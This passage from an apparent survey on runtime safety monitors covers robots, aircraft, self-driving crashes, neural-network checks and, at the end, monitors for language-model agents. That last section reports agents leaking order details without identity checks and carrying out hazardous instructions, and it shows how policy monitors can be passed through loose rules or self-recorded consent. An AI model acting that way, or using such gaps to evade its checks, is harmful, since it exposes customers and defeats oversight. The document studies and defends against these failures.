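Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulations, including a car that learned to drive round a block. Learners with shields performed better than those without in every scenario, perhaps because they spent less time on disastrous actions. The main drawback is that someone must know in advance, at least roughly, which actions are unsafe in which situations. If the model of the tank puts the inflow at 2 litres a second and the real pipe delivers 3, the tank can overflow even if the shield works as intended.

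### Checking that a proof still applies

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, deals with models that turn out to be wrong. It starts from a proof that a model of the machine and its surroundings is safe, and derives conditions to check while the machine runs. A further proof shows that as long as these conditions hold, the machine is behaving as the model allows, so the original safety proof applies to the current run.

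One kind of ModelPlex monitor checks the controller's decisions before they take effect. Another checks whether the change between successive measurements is consistent with the model.

The hospital robot's proof depends on its brakes slowing it by at least 0.5 metres per second every second. If the robot brakes from 0.80 metres per second, its speed after 0.1 seconds should be at most 0.75. If the measured speed is 0.77, perhaps because the floor is wet, the reading doesn't fit any behaviour the model allows, and the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies.

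By then the robot is already braking for a person, and braking harder may be impossible. The fallback is certain to work only if the departure from the model stays within a known limit and the robot has kept enough margin to cover it. The check is more useful if the robot hits the wet patch during a routine stop, because it can then reduce its speed before it next meets a person.

Mitsch and Platzer tested ModelPlex on already verified models of vehicles and other machines, measuring the size of the resulting monitors and the work needed to derive them. The tests show that engineers can generate such monitors for realistic models, but not how often the monitors catch a real departure from the model in time.

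### A robot for nuclear inspection

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a system of this type built for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Standard ROS software handles navigation, and a separate safety program enforces one rule: the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. When the safety program sends a stop signal, a small node replaces every speed command with zero until the signal clears.

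In simulation, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety program stopped it so often that the team adjusted the navigation software to avoid planning paths through unsafe areas, but the program still stopped the robot several times. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the limit.

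The proof behind the safety program covers less than the rule. The team's verification tool couldn't express "immediately", so they proved instead that if the program believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped:

G (too_close → F stopped)

The program itself adds the belief "stopped" right after it sends the stop signal, so the property would hold even if the robot kept moving. The team also proved that a simplified model of the overriding node sends zero speed whenever it has received a stop request. Only the tests link either proof to the robot's actual movement.

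With the delay and brakes from the earlier calculation, the 5-centimetre limit also works only below about 0.17 metres a second. A faster robot can't stop within 5 centimetres, even if it doesn't accelerate during the delay. A limit that grew with speed would be safer.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the delay in the proof, and also that sharing a laser scanner and computer with the navigation software weakens the safety program. They intend to separate the two systems in a final version, because both fail at once if the shared scanner misses an obstacle. They also warn that stopping doesn't guarantee safety if the robot is near a hazard. A robot that has stopped 4 centimetres from a wall may not be able to leave without help, since the node blocks commands to reverse as well as to advance.

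### Aircraft, which cannot simply stop

A wheeled robot can usually stop and wait for help, but an aeroplane in flight needs a fallback that keeps it flying. Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

The switching rule follows the same logic as the braking rule. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres a second, 30 degrees below the horizontal. If the roll takes one second, the aircraft loses 100 metres of height during it. If it then curves upwards at 40 metres per second squared, it follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 metres and loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 metres before it is level. The system must therefore act at least 234 metres above flat ground, and earlier if the ground ahead is rising. The aircraft is still flying after the manoeuvre, so it needs a working controller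 or a pilot.

The standards body ASTM International has turned this architecture into a standard practice for aircraft, ASTM F3269. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, summarises the 2021 version. A safety monitor checks a complex function, such as a neural-network vision system, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when the monitor detects a violation. The recovery function must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that its developers worked to an acceptable level of rigour.

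The practice also introduces the idea of coverage for the monitor, the recovery functions and the whole system. Engineers have to show that together these cover all the critical tasks. This requirement is useful because an aircraft with a perfect ground-collision monitor and a pull-up maneuver is still unprotected against running out of fuel. Schirmer and colleagues note that the standards specify what a monitor must achieve but not how to build one.

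Sometimes no good fallback exists on board. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of a drone that fails and falls to the ground about once in a thousand hours. Operating this unsafe drone may still be safe if it flies only over unpopulated areas, a restriction that takes the place of a recovery function.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Stopping can be dangerous even for a car, but sometimes moving is more dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, which also hit her. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) during a "pullover maneuver", according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned with General Motors and filed with the state regulator. She survived with severe injuries.

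The manoeuvre was a fallback. Cruise designed its cars to reduce risk and disruption after a collision, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* it filed in November 2023 with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A subsystem detected the collision and chose a response. In many cases the car pulled over, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and in others it stayed where it was.

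The subsystem selected the wrong action because its information was wrong. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi stopped after detecting the person but classified the accident as a side collision, and then began to pull over with her pinned underneath. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the car failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position.

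Pulling over is a safe response to a minor collision, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car, and the car's software couldn't tell which situation it was in. A monitor with the rule "after a collision, the car must stop or pull over" would have found no violation. A better rule would forbid any movement after a collision until the car had positive evidence that nobody was underneath or beside it. That evidence would have to come from something other than the sensors and software that had just lost track of the person. Otherwise, the rule might have permitted the same manoeuvre.

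Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA stated in the recall notice that movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. A simpler rule, that a car must always stay put after a collision, would leave some cars on railway crossings or in fast traffic. Engineers who require a machine to "reach a safe state" therefore have to specify which states are safe in which circumstances, and how the machine can recognise those circumstances when some of its sensors may have failed.

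### The cost of needless switching

An enforcing monitor that has to be sound despite delays and sensor errors will often intervene when nothing would have gone wrong. At 2 metres a second, the braking rule switches at 2.84 metres even if the high-performance controller was about to slow down. Schneider noted that a stricter rule, up to one that forbids everything, also enforces any weaker rule it implies, but may forbid harmless behaviour.

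A single needless stop causes only a short delay. If the robot brakes from 2 metres a second to a stop and immediately accelerates back at the same rate, it takes four seconds to cover a distance that would otherwise take two. The more serious problem may be a new hazard, such as a trolley running into the back of the robot. Frequent switching also removes the reason for having a high-performance controller, since the machine then behaves like its fallback most of the time.

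One response is to make the high-performance controller keep the robot farther from obstacles so that the fallback rarely has to act, as Benjumea and colleagues did when they adjusted the navigation software. Slowing down near obstacles is especially effective. At 0.5 metres a second, the braking rule gives a switching distance of only 0.37 metres, so a robot can pass through a doorway without triggering the fallback.

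Another option is to check the command the controller actually proposed instead of the worst it could propose. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* does this by predicting the state one step ahead. Suppose the robot is 2.6 metres from an obstacle and the controller proposes to stay at 2 metres a second for the next 0.2 seconds. The robot would then be 2.2 metres away and need 2.0 metres to brake, so the decision module can allow the command. This works only if the motors carry out the proposed command.

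Engineers can also replace the abrupt switch with a filter that changes a command just enough to keep it safe. At 2.0 metres from the obstacle, the braking rule allows a speed of about 1.6 metres a second, so a filter could hold the robot to that speed instead of stopping it. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such filters can chatter too, and that designs that blend the two controllers' commands are hard to certify formally. It recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power, and proposes computing the safe region at runtime for the current context instead of using one region for all conditions.

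On a dry floor, the robot in the braking example could then use 2.84 metres. On a wet floor where it brakes at 0.6 metres per second squared, it would need 4.45 metres. A fixed rule has to use the larger figure everywhere, which causes many needless stops on dry floors. An adaptive rule avoids these stops, but if a wet floor is misclassified as dry, the robot will switch 1.6 metres too late.

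## Monitoring components that learn

A robot that classifies floors as wet or dry probably does so with a neural network. This is a learned component, which means that its behaviour comes from training data and not from written rules. Robots use such networks mostly for perception, the step that turns camera images and laser readings into statements such as "pedestrian, four metres ahead". The monitors described so far check statements like this against a specification. It is much harder to check whether the statements are true, and there is a serious argument that runtime verification can't do it. The argument has four premises:

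- **No specification.** Nobody can write down precisely which images show a pedestrian.
- **Shared perception.** The monitor often gets its information about the world from the network it is supposed to check.
- **Changing conditions.** After training, the network meets conditions that its training data didn't contain.
- **Continued learning.** A network that keeps learning may drift away from the behaviour that engineers built the monitor for.

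### How far each premise holds

No formula over pixels can specify which images show a pedestrian. A person on crutches, a child in a costume and a nurse half hidden by a trolley are all pedestrians, while a life-sized figure on a poster is not. If such a formula existed, engineers wouldn't need a network. But this difficulty affects only the step from image to label. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements refer to objects, distances and times instead of pixels. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) add in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* that engineers usually understand the requirements on the whole system well, but don't fully know the conditions under which the learned part will let the system meet them.

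Whether the monitor has to share the network's perception depends on the task. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain airspace. A conventional navigation system can check that, whatever software flies the drone. A self-driving car is harder to monitor, because checking its planned manoeuvres requires the positions of other road users. If the monitor takes these from the car's own perception software, it can't detect a pedestrian whom that software has missed, just as the hospital robot's monitor received no event for the overlooked nurse.

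One compromise is a simple emergency brake with conventional software and its own sensors, though such brakes cover only some dangers. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, American Automobile Association tests found that current ones help somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

Changing conditions can greatly reduce a neural network's accuracy. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test photographs for a network that sorts pictures into ten classes. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original photographs to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4.

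Engineers have the most control over continued learning, because they can freeze the network while the robot is working and repeat their analysis after each update. Repeating the analysis may be a lot of work, since *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) warns that even small changes from retraining can invalidate everything established so far. The paper's tool reduces the work by dividing a system into components with separate requirements, so only the components that changed need new tests.

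The argument therefore rules out a complete check of a perception network's output, but not partial checks, which researchers have developed in several ways.

### Recording what neurons do in training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which outputs a number. A monitor can ignore what the image shows and check whether the neurons are behaving as they did in training. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, do this as follows:

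1. After training, run the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, record which neurons in a layer near the output are active, meaning that their output is above zero. This gives a pattern of ones and zeros.
3. Store the patterns separately for each class, such as "stop sign".
4. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons, where γ is a small number chosen by the engineers.
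5. In use, raise a warning if the pattern for a new image isn't among those stored for the class that the network chose.

With three neurons, one stored pattern 001 and γ = 1, the monitor would also accept 101, 011 and 000.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits with a 1.19% error rate. The last column of the table follows from the other numbers.

| γ | Images that triggered a warning | Warnings where the network was wrong | Share of the network's errors caught |
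|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which the monitor raises no warning 99.4% of the time and almost a third of its warnings are right. But it misses about five errors in six. In a second test, a monitor for stop signs raised a warning for 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those.

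The paper also claims a "sure guarantee", because any pattern the monitor reports as new really is outside the stored set. This is true, but a new pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the network's answer is wrong. In the last row of the table, the answer was still right in 68% of the warnings.

On/off patterns discard a lot of information, since a neuron that outputs 0.1 counts the same as one that outputs 50. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead uses the lowest and highest training values of each neuron for each class. In a small example from the paper, one neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 for a certain class and another from 0.27 to 0.39. These ranges form a box when drawn on a graph. If the network assigns a new image to that class, the monitor accepts the answer when the two neurons output 0.03 and 0.35, but rejects it when they output 0.20 and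 0.35. When the training values form separate clusters, the monitor uses several smaller boxes, which leaves less empty space inside them.

Boxes are quick to check. The monitor needed less than a millisecond per image on an ordinary laptop, even when it watched several layers. The on/off method took about eight times as long on the handwritten digits and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues also tried "octagons", which fit the training values more tightly. Boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar images than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds rather than the octagons' 121. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered other shapes and kept boxes too, partly because they need little computation. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020)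 gives a single algorithm that covers both value ranges and on/off patterns.

The false alarms came largely from too little data. When Henzinger and colleagues also built the boxes from the test images of the known classes, the false alarms necessarily disappeared, and the monitor often detected almost as many unfamiliar images as before. On a traffic-sign dataset with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they had to enlarge the boxes by 10%.

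Guérin and colleagues later tested a simple box monitor, with one box per class, on 54 combinations of network and dataset. On average it caught 75% of the network's errors, and 68% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Building the boxes without the training images that the network had misclassified raised the share of errors caught to 77%. Both kinds of monitor are specific to one set of trained weights, so engineers have to rebuild them whenever they retrain the network.

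### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The box monitor is one of many methods for out-of-distribution detection, which means detecting inputs unlike the training data. The simplest method uses the network's own confidence. A classifier normally gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor rejects the answer if the highest score is too low.

Rejecting images whose scores fall below a threshold works less well than it sounds, because training doesn't teach a network to lower its scores for unfamiliar images. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing and then showed it a fourth. The network tended to rule out one or two of the three classes completely, just as it did for the kinds it had been trained on. The threshold has to be very high, such as 0.9 or 0.99, to reject many of the unfamiliar images.

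Another group of methods measures how far the neurons' outputs are from those in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both approaches are flawed in principle because a network learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by distance. Given a random dog picture and a random familiar picture, the method scored the dog as more unfamiliar 53.7% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The network never had to distinguish dogs from cats in training, so the two produced very similar outputs. A box monitor would have the same trouble, since many of the dogs would fall inside the box for cats.

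A low confidence score has a different weakness. It shows that the network can't clearly separate its own classes, which may happen with a familiar but blurred image. Conversely, a network trained on cats and dogs can confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat if it has whatever feature separates cats from dogs. Li and colleagues find that larger networks, more data and training on sample outliers don't remove the problem.

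Engineers can instead train a separate model of what familiar data look like. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It needs about a tenth as many passes through the model as earlier methods, which matters because a robot has to check many inputs a second. Its accuracy comes close to that of the best earlier methods, and it also detects changes in robot control tasks. But Li and colleagues argue that generative models have fundamental limits too, and earlier studies they cite found that such models sometimes rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones.

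### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss dangerous errors and raise alarms when the network is right. Suppose the hospital introduces bright orange uniforms. The delivery robot's network has never processed one, so the detector would raise an alarm, even if the network still recognises the nurses as people. Now suppose a nurse in the old uniform bends down behind a trolley and the network misses her. The detector would not raise an alarm, because the scene is much like hundreds of training images.

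Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a network's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss. They could simulate such a detector because they knew which test images came from outside the original dataset. In one group of tests, the unfamiliar images belonged to none of the network's classes, so it always misclassified them. Even there, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. The detector missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

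A detector that rejected all the brightened pictures as unfamiliar would also reject many correct answers. At the first level of added brightness, the network was still right about 80% of the time, so the detector would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches. They also show that which monitor looks best depends on the test. The box monitor, for example, caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in the same way at detecting unfamiliar images. Their criterion is the right one for safety-critical systems, but it can't show how a monitor will perform in conditions the test didn't include.

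### What the learnability results rule out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* whether any algorithm could be guaranteed to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Roughly, a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as you like to the best possible result in every situation of a stated kind. Ordinary classification can have such a guarantee without any assumption about where the data come from, but detecting unfamiliar inputs can't, because the training data contain only familiar ones.

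One obstacle to detecting unfamiliar inputs is that familiar and unfamiliar sources may produce the same image, in which case the image alone is not enough to identify its source. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even without this overlap. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but there are so many that this helps little in practice.

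Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result. They showed that the absence of overlap isn't enough to make OOD detection learnable, even with no limit set in advance on the number of training examples. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many definitions of what counts as familiar, and these differ on whether the next input is familiar.

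They also show that a detector can reject every unfamiliar input if engineers know that all such inputs differ from every familiar one by more than a certain distance. The detector accepts a new input only if it lies within that distance of some training example. False alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, engineers can calculate beforehand how many examples they need.

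These theorems rule out a detector guaranteed to work on whatever the world may contain. They allow detectors for a stated kind of difference, and Fang and colleagues find theoretical support for detecting images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. A robot could plausibly detect that it has left the hospital and is standing in a car park. Nobody can guarantee such a clear difference for pedestrians, since a person in a grey coat may look very much like a grey wall. Even a detector that met every condition would only detect unfamiliar inputs, including many that the network handles correctly.

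### Rules about consistency

Some mistakes show up as contradictions, even if nobody can define the right answer. If a network labels the same object a nurse, then a trolley, then a nurse again within a second, at least one label is wrong. If the laser scanner detects something solid one metre ahead, the camera network should report some object there. Daniel Kang and colleagues introduced rules of this kind in 2018 under the name "model assertions". Guérin and colleagues describe the technique as constraining the shape of the boxes that a network draws round the objects it detects. Henzinger and colleagues note that such rules can also require labels to be stable over a video, for which other researchers developed a special temporal logic.

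A fatal crash in Arizona shows what a stability rule might catch. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby list how the car's software had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle |
| 5.2 | other |
| 4.2 | vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other |
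| 2.6 | bicycle |
| 1.5 | unknown |
| 1.2 | bicycle |

Because the label kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. A monitor checking that an object's class changed at most once in any two seconds would have reported a violation at the second change, 4.2 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 18 metres a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared can stop in three seconds.

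This calculation favours the monitor by assuming it would have recognised that all these detections were the same object. The car's own software failed at a similar task, though the monitor could have matched detections by position instead of class. The rule was also chosen with hindsight, and its value depends on how often labels flicker harmlessly in ordinary traffic. A violation wouldn't have shown which label was right, so the monitor could only have treated her as an obstacle of unknown type, but that would have been enough reason to slow down.

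Consistency between sensors can sometimes support a proof. Vin and colleagues describe an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow in the air. The camera network has no guarantee. The system uses the middle of the three values, the median. If the radar reports 20.2 metres, the laser 19.9 and the camera 35, the result is 20.2. Whenever the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is too, because it can't fall outside the range between their readings. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove the system's accuracy in those conditions and use their simulated tests for other conditions. In a snowstorm, only the radar's guarantee is left and the proof no longer applies.

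Consistency rules can't catch an error that is itself consistent, such as a network labeling a motionless nurse as a curtain in every image. Zheng and colleagues therefore want perception software to accompany a label such as "pedestrian" with the evidence for it, the place and time it applies to, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the conditions in which it is reliable. The software should also report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

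### Monitoring the physical outcome

Engineers can also specify what the machine must do instead of what the network must output. Torfah and colleagues illustrate this with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images, and a controller steers accordingly. The requirement is that the aircraft must not be more than 2.5 metres off the line for more than ten time steps, which engineers can specify without defining what a centreline looks like in the rain.

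During a real run, the aircraft can't check this directly if the camera is its only means of measuring the distance. The monitor therefore predicts violations from other information:

1. Simulate many runs at different times of day, in different weather and from different starting positions. The simulator knows the aircraft's true position.
2. Cut each run into short segments. Label each one according to whether the aircraft strays too far soon afterwards, allowing enough time for a human or a simpler controller to take over.
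3. Train a monitor to predict the label from facts that the aircraft can measure reliably in use, such as the weather and the time of day.

Torfah and colleagues suggest excluding both the camera images and the network's output from the monitor's inputs. This avoids the problem of the monitor and the network sharing the same perception. For example, if the network steers badly in heavy rain, the monitor can hand over control when heavy rain starts, without analyzing any images.

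One disadvantage, as with any use of simulation, is that the monitor covers only the conditions that somebody modelled. It is also a learned component, though a much simpler one than TaxiNet. Finally, it captures the weaknesses of only one version of the network. An earlier project used the same tools to find failures in TaxiNet and removed several of them by retraining. A monitor built before the retraining would have kept warning about problems that no longer existed.

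### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a network makes one dangerous error in every 10,000 inputs. A monitor catches 95% of these errors and raises a false alarm on only 1% of the other inputs. In a million inputs, there are 100 errors, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 inputs that the network handled correctly. The proportion of alarms that are right is

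95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.0094, or about 1%.

If the camera takes ten images a second, it takes a million in just under 28 hours, and the monitor raises an alarm about every ten seconds. The monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be right.

The same arithmetic affects published results. In the digit test by Cheng and colleagues, almost a third of the warnings were right, but the network made an error on one image in 84. If it made one error in 10,000 and the monitor were otherwise unchanged, only about 0.4% of the warnings would be right. The 68% that Guérin and colleagues measured for boxes would drop similarly, because they filled their tests with images the network was likely to get wrong.

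Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but less than it would if the monitor's mistakes on successive images were independent. If they were, acting only after three consecutive alarms would cut false alarms to one in a million. The monitor would still catch 86% of errors that lasted for three images, and almost 99% of the alarms it acted on would be right. But successive images from a moving robot are nearly identical, so an odd reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two as well.

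### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Some newer robots use a single network for the whole task. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs the robot's movements. The model may not produce an intermediate label, such as "cup", for a monitor to check, and writing a specification for every possible instruction is impractical.

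*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for these models. Like the box monitor, it uses the model's internal features, but it learns from recorded runs that failed as well as ones that succeeded. It turns the features into a single number, the likelihood that the task will fail. The paper tests the detector on tasks it wasn't trained on. The detector can work on new tasks because the features distinguish success from failure in a similar way across tasks.

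The tests covered three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, in simulation and on real robots. *SAFE* sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction and reports the best balance between accuracy and detection time among the methods it compared. These two goals conflict because a slipping cup is easier to recognise when it has nearly left the gripper, but by then the robot can no longer stop, go back or ask for help. Even the best-ranked detector may therefore not give a particular robot enough time to stop.

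Training a detector on failures has a big advantage, because it learns to predict bad outcomes and not just to flag unfamiliar inputs. This is practical because today's models still fail often on new tasks. Frequent failures also mean that a larger share of alarms are correct. Suppose a robot fails in 30% of its attempts, and a detector catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the successful attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it raises 285 correct alarms and 7 false ones, so almost 98% of its alarms are correct. If the robot improved until it failed once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. There would also be few recorded failures for training a better detector.

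The detector also has the weakness of shared perception. If the robot's camera doesn't capture the edge of a glass table, the model's internal features can't reveal that the cup is about to miss the table. Fine-tuning the model may change those features, so developers then have to test the detector again and probably retrain it.

### The case for an imperfect monitor

Defenders of these monitors can accept nearly all of this criticism and still point out that all 100 errors in the million inputs would go through without a monitor, and only five would with one. Bloomfield and Rushby, who doubt that anyone can yet show learned perception to be dependable, still see value in a second learned system that checks the first. Their model is the nuclear power station, which has three layers of protection. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range,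 and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target, but the limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

A self-driving car could follow the same plan, with a learned driving system, a different learned system that watches for danger, and a conventional emergency brake. The second layer needs its own perception, or it will miss whatever the first one misses, but it can be simpler. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that it could put a generous safety zone round every object without deciding whether the object is a bicycle or a pedestrian. Such a system wouldn't have depended on the changing labels in the Arizona crash. The whole safety argument still has to address how far the layers' failures coincide.

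Whether the monitor reduces harm also depends on what happens after an alarm. In the base-rate example, the monitor raises about 105 false alarms for every error it catches. If every uncaught error would cause a collision, the monitor does more good than harm as long as fewer than one in 105 false alarms causes a similar collision. If only one uncaught error in 100 would cause a collision, the limit falls to about one in 10,500. A hospital robot that slows to walking pace for a second would easily meet either limit. A car that brakes hard on a motorway might not, because the driver behind may fail to react. The defenders' case is therefore strongest when the response is gentle, and a monitor with many false alarms should trigger something milder than an emergency stop.

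Warnings can also be useful when nobody acts on them individually. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers count them. If a monitor normally raises a warning for 60 images in 10,000, and the figure rises to 500 after the hospital replaces its lighting, conditions have probably changed in a way that affects the network. Most of the 500 warnings may still be false, but the developers now have a reason to collect new images and test the network again.

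## Monitoring agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls. When part of the model's output has the form of a call, such as one to refund order 17 to a credit card, a surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates another call or a final answer. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) that the model's reasoning affects outside systems only through these calls.

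An agent's tool calls suit runtime verification because each can serve as an event, with a name and labelled arguments. Camera images lack this structure, and nobody can specify which pixels show a pedestrian. Most tool calls are also purely digital, so a monitor can delay one while checking it.

### An identity check before a refund

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent must verify a customer's identity before it issues a refund:

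G (refund → O verified)

The past-time formula O p means that p is true now or was true at some earlier step. The rule is a safety property, because no later event can repair a refund issued without verification. In the trace below, the monitor checks each call before the tool runs.

| Step | Proposed call | Rule as written | Rule that also requires the verified customer to own the order |
|---|---|---|---|
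| 1 | Refund order 17, which belongs to Ana | block | block |
| 2 | Look up the customer by email (result: Ana) | allow | allow |
| 3 | Refund order 17 | allow | allow |
| 4 | Refund order 23, which belongs to Ben | allow | block |

The refund at step 1 never takes place, so the agent can still complete the task correctly. At step 4, the rule as written lets Ana collect Ben's refund. To prevent this, the monitor has to compare the results and arguments of different calls and look up the order's owner in the shop's database.

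Agents do break such rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a simulated customer wanted to return a digital camera. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without verifying the customer's identity, even though a second language model was checking the agent's actions against the shop's policy.

### Rules with triggers and responses

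The most direct approach is a list of rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which every rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. For example, before a bank transfer (the trigger), if the recipient is not a verified family member (the condition), the agent must ask the user to confirm (the action). A rule can also stop the agent, run a prescribed action, or have the model examine its own plan. These responses serve the same purpose as handlers in monitoring-oriented programming.

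Wang and colleagues tested runtime rules on a simulated household robot with ten kinds of hazardous instruction, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The pouring rule lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the agent if the target isn't on the list. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With them, it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

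The researchers also gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of the programs it wrote, and the researchers judged 58 of those harmless. In both tests, they had written the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the results provide little evidence about hazards that nobody has listed.

### Checking a call while the model generates it

If a monitor simply rejects a bad call, the task may end there. Agent-C, the system built by Kamath and colleagues, makes the model generate a different call instead:

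1. The model generates the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds this call to the trace and uses an automatic solver to determine whether the session could still end in a way that satisfies the specification.
3. If it could, the tool runs.
4. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call, goes back to the point where the call began, and has the model generate another.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message for the model and doesn't run the tool.

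Agent-C can go back to the start of the call only if it has access to the probabilities of all the model's possible next words. Companies that host closed models don't provide these, so Agent-C has to resubmit the whole prompt to those models. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The agent followed every rule with both methods, but it completed 42.1% of retail tasks within the policy when Agent-C went back to the start of the call and 36.5% when Agent-C resubmitted the prompt.

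The main tests used τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, followed the retail policy in 93% of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-32B, the larger open model, did so in 38%. AgentSpec raised the figure for Qwen3-32B to 84%, and Agent-C raised it to 100% for both models. Agent-C also raised the share of retail tasks that Claude completed within the policy from 76.5% to 80.5%. However, it increased the average time per task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

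### Conformance and harm

Kamath and colleagues describe their result as "perfect safety", with 100% conformance and 0% harm, even when the simulated customer was malicious. They prove that Agent-C passes on only calls consistent with the specification, so conformance below 100% would have meant a programming mistake or a wrong assumption.

The second figure adds nothing to the first, because a run counts as harmful only if the agent breaks the policy and also achieves the attacker's goal. A run that follows every written rule is therefore not counted as harmful, whatever happens to the customer.

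Harmful runs could pass. The retail policy lets the agent identify customers by their email address, so a former partner who knows Sofia's address could read her order history. Another rule requires refunds to go to either the original payment method or an existing gift card in the user's account. The formal version printed in the paper checks only that the name of the payment method contains "gift_card", not whose card it is. The refund tool or another rule may check ownership, but the example shows that a condition can be lost in translation even when researchers consider the result faithful.

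The policy also requires the customer's explicit agreement to some actions. The researchers added a tool that records agreement in the trace, where the monitor can check for it, but the agent itself calls this tool. If the model mistakes "I'll think about it" for a yes, the trace will pass the monitor's check even though the customer hasn't agreed.

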